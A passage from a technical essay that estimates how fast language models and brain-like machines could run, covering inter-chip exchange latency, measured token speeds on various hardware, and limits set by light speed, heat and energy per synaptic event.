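| 8 | 3.8 ms | 210 | 260 |
| 64 | 0.47 ms | 680 | 1,700 |
| 512 | 0.06 ms | 940 | 6,300 |
| No limit | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Adding chips splits up the reading and the arithmetic, but every chip still has to wait for all 200 exchanges. Going from 8 chips to 512 makes the model only 4.5 times faster if each exchange takes 5 µs, but 24 times faster if each takes 0.5 µs.

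Erdil (2025) points out in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that chips could also fetch the next layer's weights while they wait. One layer of the example model takes up 1 gigabyte, and an H100 has 50 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, so 20 chips could together hold a whole layer in advance. Much of the reading would then happen during the exchanges, but the ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens a second would stay the same.

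When a model serves many users, the chips can calculate for one group while they exchange results for another. In *SiFAR*, a 2026 paper on faster exchanges, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues explain that this fails when a model writes a single text as fast as possible, because there is too little arithmetic to keep the chips busy during the exchanges.

### How fast an exchange can be

The 5 µs in the example is realistic for GPUs, but software makes a large difference. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) timed small exchanges among four of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. A standard method took 11.0 µs, and their new one took 2.37 µs. The table shows how various latencies would affect the speed of the 100-layer model if reading and arithmetic took no time.

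| Exchange | Latency | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| One common method on eight H100s | 30 µs | 170 tokens/s |
| Standard method on four GB200s | 11.0 µs | 450 tokens/s |
| New method on four GB200s | 2.37 µs | 2,100 tokens/s |
| Hardware minimum on GB200s | 1.404 µs | 3,600 tokens/s |

Shen and colleagues calculated the hardware minimum for an exchange from two measurements. Data has to travel between a chip's processing cores and its shared on-chip memory twice, at 0.306 µs each time, and from one chip to another once, at 0.792 µs. They call the total, about 1.4 µs, the "speed of light" for an exchange. A signal covers 4 metres of cable in about 20 ns, less than 2% of that total, so better electronics could greatly reduce the minimum.

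Chips spend much of the time above the minimum on coordination. In most methods, each chip waits at a barrier until all the others have confirmed that their data is ready. In *flash-comm*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2026) found that on eight B300 GPUs a barrier alone took 4.33 µs, while a method without one completed a whole 1-kilobyte exchange in 3.33 µs. Their software marks readiness in the data itself, so a chip can use each block as soon as it arrives. This cut exchange latency by a median of 29%, but the time per token fell by only 2% to 7%. In the workload they examined, exchanges took 1.68 ms of each 14.73 ms decoding step.

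Splitting a small model across more chips increases the share of time spent on exchanges between them. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that exchanges take 30% to 40% of decoding time. Taneja and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on one H200 GPU and then on eight. The time per token fell from 2.73 ms to 1.43 ms, so the model ran less than twice as fast on eight GPUs as on one.

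On eight chips, exchanges took 0.43 ms, about 30% of the time. The model has 32 layers and needs 64 exchanges, so each took an average of 6.7 µs. The rest of the work took 1 ms, but would have taken 0.34 ms if the chips had shared it perfectly. Delays inside the chips and poor use of their memory bandwidth therefore added more time than the links did. When the researchers removed the exchanges to measure their effect on speed, the model ran 43% faster, though its output was meaningless.

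Chips also wait when the work is uneven. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. If several tokens are sent to the same expert, the chip that holds it falls behind and the others wait. *FLINT* (2026) identifies this imbalance as the main cause of waiting when a model is too large for one chip and has to be spread over many. More memory per chip would reduce both the waiting and the number of messages.

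### Two estimates of the limit

Erdil calculated how fast language models could run on H100s if cost didn't matter, and found that each model runs fastest on a certain number of chips. Adding more slows it down, because results have to pass through more chips in every exchange. In the simplest version of the calculation, an exchange among *N* chips takes about 2 µs × (√*N* − 1). Each layer needs four exchanges instead of two, because at this scale engineers have to split the tables of weights by both row and column.

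For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, the best number is 26 chips:

exchanges: 80 × 4 × 2 µs × (√26 − 1) ≈ 2.6 ms

weight reading: 140 GB ÷ (26 × 3.3 TB/s) ≈ 1.6 ms

This gives about 234 tokens a second, and the chips spend over 60% of the time waiting on exchanges. By the same method, Llama 3 8B could reach 966 tokens a second on 11 chips, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, could reach 148 on 42 chips.

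Erdil notes that without latency, an owner could keep quadrupling a model's speed by doubling the cost per token. With latency, the speed of a model that uses all its weights falls roughly with the square root of its size. Measurements that Google published in 2022 fit this rule. Three versions of its PaLM model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, took at least 4, 13 and 32 ms per token. Scaling up from the smallest model's 4 ms, the rule predicts 11 and 33 ms for the two larger ones.

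Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Efficient LLM Inference* because they assume faster links. In their calculations, an exchange takes 0.2 µs among a few chips and 1.5 µs among up to 128, and each layer needs three exchanges. Llama 3 70B then reaches about 490 tokens a second on 8 chips and 2,100 on 128, where exchanges still take up three-quarters of the time.

Much of the ninefold gap between 234 and 2,100 tokens a second comes from exchange latency. Erdil's formula gives 8 µs per exchange for the 26-chip machine, which is pessimistic now that Shen and colleagues have achieved 2.37 µs on four newer chips. At 2.37 µs per exchange, the same 26 H100s would generate about 420 tokens a second.

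Davies and colleagues compare four possible limits on decoding: memory capacity, memory bandwidth, arithmetic and synchronisation, which is the time spent on exchanges between chips. Arithmetic is rarely the limit, as generating one user's text uses no more than 1% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Memory capacity matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Llama 3 405B needs about 409 gigabytes for a single user with a very long text. Bandwidth determines how quickly the chips can read this data, but faster memory brings little benefit unless exchanges take about 1 µs or less.

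They conclude that memory technologies then close to market could give each user 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second, even with very long texts. Reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms. These figures are upper limits. A more detailed simulation of one chip design gave 463 tokens a second, while their method predicted 1,053. On a real H100, a multiplication that should have taken 146 µs took 736 µs.

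### Speeds measured in 2026

Some of the fastest machines keep the weights on the processor chips because GPUs are slow to read them. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, for example, joins 256 chips with about 500 megabytes of memory each. A message takes 350 ns to travel between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. The next-fastest public service produced 870.

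This is the best independent figure, but the comparison favors Nvidia because Artificial Analysis sent requests one at a time to a private test service, while the public services were also handling other customers. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second on the same model, or 91 µs per token. That is enough time for 260 messages in a row at 350 ns each, but only 18 exchanges at 5 µs each. The machine could not have run at that speed with ordinary GPU exchanges unless each pass through the model produced many tokens.

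Cerebras, another chip company, makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, so messages between its parts don't have to leave the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that it runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 1,900 tokens a second. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) claims up to 750 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Er, who works for Cerebras, also says this is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5, a leading model, runs at about 70 tokens a second on its ordinary service.

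The startup Taalas goes further and builds the model's weights into the chip's circuits. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* (2026) reports speeds of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B on a single chip. Taalas made these measurements itself, but it also put a demonstration online, which runs at 15,000 to 20,000 tokens a second depending on the question, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Un nuovo chip demolisce le prestazioni di Nvidia H200*. But each new model needs a new chip. AMD nevertheless agreed in August 2026 to buy the company, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

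| Hardware | Model | Weights | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 GPU | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 370 | Taneja and colleagues |
| Eight H200 GPUs | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 700 | Taneja and colleagues |
| Cerebras wafer | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 1,900 | not stated |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 14,357 to 16,960 | Taalas |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
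| Cerebras wafers | GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | up to 750 | Cerebras |

Links between chips would slow a fast processor like the Taalas chip far more than a slower one. The Taalas chip generates 16,960 tokens a second, or one every 59 µs. Dividing each layer over several chips would add 90 µs per token for the 64 exchanges, even at the hardware minimum that Shen and colleagues calculated for GB200s. The speed would drop to about 6,700 tokens a second. The same 90 µs would make little difference to a single H200, which takes 2,730 µs per token.

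### Work that tolerates slow links

These delays don't limit a data centre's total throughput, because it can run separate copies of a model that need almost no communication with one another. A central computer only has to send each request to one copy.

*DWDP* (2026) describes a way to divide a model so that chips in a service with many users can run without waiting for one another, but it requires high-bandwidth links. This helps when some requests are much longer than others and would otherwise hold up the rest.

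Training can tolerate even slower links. Ordinarily, all the copies of a model being trained must combine their updates after every step. DiLoco, a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, lets each copy take several hundred steps on its own share of the training text. The copies then average the changes to their weights and continue from the result. In tests with eight copies, this worked about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. If a step took one second, the copies would need to communicate only every eight minutes or so, and a delay of a tenth of a second between continents would be negligible.

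A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time and continues training while the messages travel. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents. If a copy of the model is too large for one chip, the chips that hold it still need fast links to one another. These methods let a training run use more chips over slow links, but they don't make the finished model write faster.

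### Fewer exchanges for each token

Designers can also make a language model less dependent on fast links. One option is to run the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel instead of one after the other, as Google did in PaLM. Erdil calculates that this can halve the number of exchanges between chips.

Another option is to use fewer, wider layers. In Erdil's calculation, the shortest possible time per token grows in proportion to the number of layers but more slowly with their width. Halving the number of layers and widening the remaining ones to keep the same number of weights would cut that time by about 37%. However, the model may get worse at problems that need many steps of computation to produce a single token.

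Speculative decoding gets more tokens out of each pass through the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in parallel, as it does with the tokens of a prompt. It keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects. If it accepts each token with a probability of 80%, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens on average. Drafting also takes time, and Erdil estimates that the method roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost.

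Engineers can also give each chip several whole layers instead of a slice of every layer. Results then cross a link only after a chip finishes its last layer. On GPUs this doesn't speed up a single text, because the chips read their weights one after another rather than at the same time. A chip with its weights built in doesn't need to read them, so this layout suits it much better.

Taalas plans a multi-chip version for much larger models. Suppose it used 51 chips like the current one to run a model with 405 billion weights and 126 layers. If each layer took as long as it does now, about 1.8 µs, the layers would take 232 µs per token. Passing results between chips at 350 ns per transfer would add only 18 µs, so the model would generate about 4,000 tokens a second. This estimate is optimistic because larger layers would probably take longer. Dividing every layer over several chips instead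 would add about 350 µs for exchanges, even at the GB200's hardware minimum.

### How much faster could models become?

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that language models are still far from the physical limits on their speed. Gwern starts with a programming task that a 70-billion-weight model on Cerebras hardware finished in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements cut this to about 10 ms, or 150 times faster.

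Some improvements reduce the number of tokens. A programming language designed for AI could express a program much more briefly, and training could compress a model's long chains of reasoning into a few steps. Others reduce the work per token, for example by removing layers or merging several into one. The rest are hardware changes, such as faster clocks, stronger cooling and circuits with a model's weights built in. To make up for the lost quality, Gwern suggests running ten small models in parallel and having another model pick the best answer.

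The Taalas chip has since shown that building the weights into the hardware can bring a large gain in speed, at least for a small model, but not enough to meet Gwern's target of 10 ms. The original task took up to 2,250 tokens at 1,500 tokens a second. Writing that many in 10 ms would require 225,000 tokens a second, about 13 times the Taalas chip's speed of 17,000. To meet the target on that chip, the program and all the reasoning behind it would have to fit into 170 tokens.

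Links between chips need not rule this out, because a small enough model runs on one chip. It is uncertain whether such a small model could do the work of a large one. Picking the best of ten answers helps when at least one is right, but not when the model never finds the solution. The target is even harder to reach for a model that needs many chips. A model with 100 layers and exchanges that take 0.5 µs could complete at most 100 passes in 10 ms.

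### Tokens per second and the speed of thought

People read about 4 to 7 tokens a second, according to Taneja and colleagues. They speak conversational English at around 150 words a minute, or roughly 3 to 6 tokens a second, depending on how many tokens a word takes. Epoch AI notes that until a few years ago, developers considered 10 tokens a second fast enough because users couldn't read any faster.

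If the human pace is 5 tokens a second, a leading model at 70 tokens a second is 14 times as fast as a person, GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 is 150 times as fast, and Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 is nearly 700 times as fast. Of the systems in the table of measured speeds, only the Taalas chip exceeds 1,000 times the human pace. It reaches around 3,000 times, but runs by far the least capable kind of model.

These ratios compare rates of writing and reading, which are a poor guide to the speed of thought. A person may think for an hour before saying one sentence, and much of that thinking isn't in words. A model's visible reasoning can include false starts and repetition, so generating tokens faster doesn't always mean faster progress. A weak model may also need thousands of tokens for a problem that a better one solves in a hundred, or may never solve it.

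Counting sequential steps avoids some of these problems. A 100-layer model generating 1,000 tokens a second takes 100,000 sequential steps a second, about 1,000 times as many as the brain's hundred or so. But nobody knows whether one layer does as much useful work as one round of signalling between neurons.

A fairer test would give a person and a model the same problem and measure how long each takes to solve it to the same standard. The result would depend on the problem and on how long the model waited for programs to run, websites to load or experiments to finish. Faster links between its chips would not shorten those waits.

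## Size, light and heat: the physical ceiling on a fast brain-like machine

Most of the delay in today's machines comes from memory, software and the electronics at the ends of each link, and engineers can keep reducing it. Even if they removed all of it, signals still could not travel faster than light, and the machine would still have to get rid of its heat.

### The light-speed ceiling

In a brain, a spike's travel time is the length of its path divided by the speed of the axon. In a machine, it is at least the length of the machine's path divided by the speed of its signals. Dividing the first time by the second gives the highest speed-up at which the spike can still arrive on time:

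maximum speed-up = (signal speed in the machine ÷ axon speed) × (brain path ÷ machine path)

A spike travelling at 10 metres per second takes 15 ms to cover 15 centimetres. Light in glass fibre crosses a machine 30 metres wide in 150 ns, so the speed-up can be at most 100,000×. The table also gives the limits for the fastest axons in the human brain, which may reach about 30 metres per second.

| Width of machine | Limit for 10 m/s axons | Limit for 30 m/s axons |
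|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 20,000,000× | 6,700,000× |
| 1 m | 3,000,000× | 1,000,000× |
| 30 m | 100,000× | 33,000× |
| 1 km | 3,000× | 1,000× |

These limits assume the machine keeps the brain's layout, so every connection grows in the same proportion. If engineers placed neurons at random, two neighbouring neurons with a 0.5 ms delay between them could end up 30 metres apart, and the limit would fall to about 3,300×. If all the nodes in that machine had to exchange spikes every 0.1 ms of brain time, the limit would fall to about 670×.

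Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, derives a looser limit from brain rhythms. Distant neurons can join the same rhythm only if a signal passes between them within one cycle, so a network's maximum width is the signal speed divided by the frequency. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a network the size of a large data centre, about 100,000 square metres, could keep a rhythm of a million cycles a second. That is about 170,000 times faster than the rhythm Shainline associates with activity across the whole human cortex, which has about six cycles a second.

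The ceiling formula limits a machine that wide to 10,000× brain speed. Shainline allows a signal a whole cycle (about 170 ms of brain time) to cross the network, while the formula allows 15 ms. Shainline also uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 1.5 times its speed in fibre.

As a check, Shainline applies the rhythm rule to the brain. For signals travelling at 2 metres per second and a rhythm of six cycles a second, the rule allows a sheet of cortex 33 centimetres wide with 19 billion neurons, close to the 16 billion in a human cortex. But this match depends on assuming that the cortex has an area of 0.095 square metres. The more usual figure is about a quarter of a square metre, in which case the sheet would cover less than half of the cortex.

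### Delay in very large computers

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time its parts take to complete one step:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step)

For a brain 0.1 metres long, with signals travelling at 100 metres per second and steps of 1 ms, S is 1. For a microprocessor of the time, S was between 0.001 and 0.01, and for the internet it was about 3. The brain's figure is probably too low, because few axons in the cortex carry signals at close to 100 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, S would be 10.

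Sandberg calculates that a mind running at human speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres wide, because people act as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds and light covers that distance in 100 ms. By the same reasoning, a mind running at 1,000,000× human speed could be up to 30 metres wide. The ceiling formula limits a machine of that size to 100,000×, because it also requires individual spikes to arrive on time.

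Sandberg thinks a larger machine could still be one mind if it had several levels. Small local parts would do most of the processing quickly, and slower levels above them would intervene when needed. He thinks people already work this way, since they often act several hundred milliseconds before they are conscious of it. This design would suit new spiking hardware but not an emulation, which has to keep the brain's relative delays.

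Larger machines also need proportionally more space for wiring. Doubling a machine's width at the same density gives it eight times as many processors and links. The long links are also twice as long, so they take up 16 times the volume. One of Sandberg's examples is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, in which only 1% of the links are long-range. Those links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface.

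### A chip of two square kilometres

Erdil calculated that a 2-square-kilometre chip, about 1.4 kilometres wide, with 10¹⁵ multipliers could run its shared clock at only 300 times the brain's rate. The calculation assumes that a signal must cross the chip within a single tick, but in a brain the longest trips take many steps. If the chip had the same relative delays as a brain, it could reach about 2,100 times the brain's rate.

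The chip engineer's alternative, some 10,000 chips with optical links, would work like an assembly line, with each multiplier starting on its next input while earlier results were still travelling. This removes the limit on clock speed and raises throughput, but it doesn't shorten the time any one result takes to travel. A participant in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* made the same point about language models, saying that each token is still delayed if signals need more clock ticks to cross the machine.

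The two sides were also describing machines of different sizes. The engineer's had 175 billion connections and about 310 square metres of silicon. Erdil's had 10¹⁵ multipliers, so each of the 10,000 chips would have to cover 200 square metres. With chips the size of an H100, the machine would need about 2 billion of them.

Erdil suggested that a slow clock might produce so little heat that engineers could stack the silicon. If the layers were 1 millimetre apart, including room for cooling, 2 square kilometres would fit into a cube less than 13 metres wide, and the speed of light would allow a speed-up of about 240,000×. But heat would limit the machine long before light did. An H100 draws 700 watts at full speed. If power rises in proportion to the clock rate, the cube would use about 190 gigawatts at 240,000×. Cooling it with water that warmed by 50 °C would take about 900 cubic metres a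 second. Even if the water filled the cube's whole cross-section, leaving no space for chips, it would have to flow at nearly 6 metres a second. At 10,000×, the cube would use 8 gigawatts and need 38 cubic metres of water a second.

### Energy per synaptic event

The best recent measurement of a brain simulation's energy use comes from the record run by Schöfmann and colleagues. Their four chips used about 11,400 joules to simulate 15 minutes of activity in a square millimetre of cortex. The neurons fired about 223 million times, and each spike reached 3,880 synapses on average, so each synaptic event took about 13 nanojoules (nJ, billionths of a joule). The power needed for a whole brain is then

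power = energy per event × events per second × speed-up

At 10¹⁴ events a second, which is within AI Impacts' range for the human brain, this comes to 1.3 megawatts at human speed.

| Speed-up | Power at 13 nJ per event |
|---|---|
| 1× | 1.3 megawatts |
| 100× | 130 megawatts |
| 1,000× | 1.3 gigawatts |
| 1,000,000× | 1.3 terawatts |

The third figure is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the last is roughly a third of the world's electricity. A day of brain activity takes about 32 megawatt-hours at any speed if the energy per event stays the same. A faster machine has to draw that energy, and shed it as heat, in less time.

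The number of events is a large source of uncertainty. AI Impacts' full range gives 0.24 to 8.4 megawatts at human speed, and the more active neurons that Kauth and colleagues assume would raise the power to about 130 megawatts.

The 13 nJ also covers only the four chips, not the host computer, the power supplies or the cooling. The 48 nJ reported for neuroAIx covers whole circuit boards with their external memory, so part of the gap between the two machines comes from what each team measured. The lowest figure in the comparison by Schöfmann and colleagues is 9 nJ, an estimate that covers only the circuits of one FPGA. Senk and colleagues recommend measuring at the wall socket and including the communication equipment, which would raise the 13 nJ figure. A whole-brain machine would also send spikes much further than four neighbouring chips do.

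Energy use per event has fallen quickly, from as much as 9.9 microjoules in 2018. Higher speed doesn't seem to require more energy per event. The reduced model on the BrainScaleS-1 wafer used about 12 nJ at 10,000×, close to the 10 nJ or so that Senk and colleagues project for FPGA-type hardware at 100×.

Senk and colleagues cite estimates that the brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules (fJ, millionths of a nanojoule) per event, so the chips use between 17,000 and 700,000 times as much energy per event. At 10¹⁴ events a second, the estimates for the brain give 2 to 76 watts, a range that includes its actual power of roughly 20 watts.

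### How heat makes the machine larger

Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool, but its signals have further to travel. Suppose the machine is a flat square that can shed a fixed amount of heat per square metre. Running it four times as fast produces four times the heat, so it needs four times the area and becomes twice as wide. Signals moving at the speed of light then take twice as long to cross it, which halves the maximum speed at which it can run.

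The two limits meet at a speed-up that follows from the ceiling formula. For axons at 10 metres per second and a brain path of 15 centimetres, the maximum speed-up multiplied by the machine's width is 3 million metres. Combining this with the area needed for cooling gives

highest speed-up = ((3,000,000 m)² × heat removed per m² ÷ power at human speed)^(1/3)

The table uses two cooling rates. The first, 10 kilowatts per square metre, is an assumed value for a densely packed building. The second, 1 megawatt per square metre, is about what a high-end processor gives off, so it describes chips laid edge to edge.

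| Energy per event | Highest speed-up at 10 kW/m² | Highest speed-up at 1 MW/m² |
|---|---|---|
| 13 nJ (today's best chips) | 4,100× | 19,000× |
| 0.013 nJ | 41,000× | 190,000× |
| 760 fJ (upper estimate for the brain) | 110,000× | 490,000× |

At 4,100×, the machine would be about 730 metres wide and use more than 5 gigawatts. To also match axons that carry signals at 30 metres per second, it would have to run at about half the speeds in the table. The limit rises with the cube root of both energy efficiency and cooling capacity, so chips that use a thousandth of the energy raise it only tenfold, and cooling that works ten times as well only about doubles it.

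Stacking the chips raises the limit until the coolant takes up too much room. Sandberg worked this out for a sphere in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* The pipes near the surface must carry all the heat from the interior, so in a large sphere the space left for computing grows only with the square of the radius. The pipes also push the processors apart, which lengthens the delays between them. Sandberg also considers reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. Slowing such a machine to about 3% of full speed cuts its heat a thousandfold, so the method suits large, slow computers much better than fast ones.

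Even a machine as efficient as the brain would overheat if it ran fast enough. Cannell calculates in *Brain Efficiency* that a brain-sized device using 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second, and its surface would give off about as much heat per square metre as a GPU. At a billion steps a second it would use 10 megawatts, and without cooling its surface would be hotter than the sun's.

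### Is there a minimum energy for a wire?

Longer wires can also use more energy, and Cannell argues that ordinary chip wires already use close to the minimum possible. Cannell starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Thermal noise would keep flipping a bit with so little energy, so Cannell estimates that a fast, reliable bit needs up to about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Noise similarly limits how thin nerve fibres can be. Castelvecchi, in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, explains that in a much thinner axon, a single membrane channel opening at random could set off a false spike.

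Cannell then treats a wire as a row of segments about 1 nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at that energy. Each segment uses the minimum energy to pass the bit to the next. A millimetre of wire has a million segments, so sending a bit that far takes roughly 100 fJ. Lower voltages and heavy error correction could reduce this to 10 fJ. Real chip wires use 10 to 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, which Cannell takes as support for the model.

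In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes disputes the model. He argues that a wire's losses depend on its resistance, capacitance and inductance, not on the wavelength of its electrons. In his example, the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over 0.1 ns. A signal crosses the wire much faster than that, so the voltage rises along its whole length at once. Neighbouring segments never hold different bits, and nothing is copied or erased between them, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to each nanometre.

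Erdil proposed testing the model on a long cable, and a commenter called spxtr did the calculation for 100 metres of coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces the calculation. With 1 watt of input power, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 gigabits a second. That is less than 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Spxtr attributes the higher losses on chips to engineering constraints.

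The cable doesn't show that chips could do as well, because it is far too thick to fit on one, and the calculation leaves out the electronics at each end. Cannell replied that electrons travel further between collisions in a large wire, so its segments are longer, and that the model then gives about the right energy for a coaxial cable. But if the length of a segment depends on the wire, 10 fJ per millimetre isn't a general minimum. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, came to think the segment model was probably invalid. Cannell's figures still describe the wires on present chips fairly well.

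The dispute matters little for speed for now, because long-range wires would use a small share of the power. At one spike per axon per second, the traffic between cortical areas is roughly 310 gigabits a second. Sending it 30 metres at 100 fJ per bit per millimetre would take about 0.9 kilowatts at human speed and 0.9 megawatts at 1,000×. The second figure is less than a thousandth of the 1.3 gigawatts that today's chips would use. Wire energy would become important only after the energy per event had fallen about a thousandfold, and by then designers could send long-range messages as light. Cannell accepts that optical links use far less energy over long distances, but considers their parts too bulky for the short wires that make up most of a chip.

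Wires use more energy in machines that keep memory separate from processing. Cannell calculates that moving all of a brain's connection strengths 3 centimetres from memory to processor would take 3 kilojoules. Doing this at every step would take 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second, and 300 megawatts at 1,000 times that speed.

### Which limit comes first

The order of the limits depends on how detailed the machine is. The table is for a machine the size of a human brain, built from parts like today's.

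| Limit | Speed-up at which it applies |
|---|---|
| Neuron updates and memory access in a detailed emulation on 20,000 GPUs | 1× to 5× |
| Link latency, if nodes exchange spikes every 0.1 ms | about 30× |
| Link latency, if nodes exchange spikes every 1 ms | about 300× |
| Power of 1.3 gigawatts | 1,000× |
| Heat and the speed of light together | 4,100× to 19,000× |

Adding processors raises the first of these limits, and hardware with simple neurons and local memory avoids it, so the links become the main obstacle. With faster links, power would be the next limit. The speed of light matters only after all of these, unless the machine spans several kilometres.

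Much better parts could change this order. In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018) describe a design in which superconducting circuits do the computing and send spikes as faint pulses of light, ideally single photons. They calculate that liquid helium could cool such a network at any size. A 30-centimetre wafer would hold a million neurons and 200 million synapses and use about 1 watt. Its neurons could fire up to 20 million times a second.

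A machine with 170 trillion synapses would need 850,000 wafers. The wafers would use less than a megawatt, but Shainline estimates that refrigeration takes about a kilowatt for every watt they release, or 850 megawatts in total. Each synapse would be almost a thousand times as wide as a biological one, because optical components can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light. Laid flat, the wafers would cover 60,000 square metres, and the speed of light would limit the machine to about 12,000×. Stacked 1 centimetre apart, they would form a cube less than 9 metres wide, which would raise that limit to about 360,000×. The neurons would then limit the machine first, because their 20 million spikes a second is 100,000 times Bostrom's peak rate for a biological neuron.

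These are calculations for a machine that nobody has built. Shainline thinks the hardest near-term step is making light sources and detectors on the same chips as the electronics.
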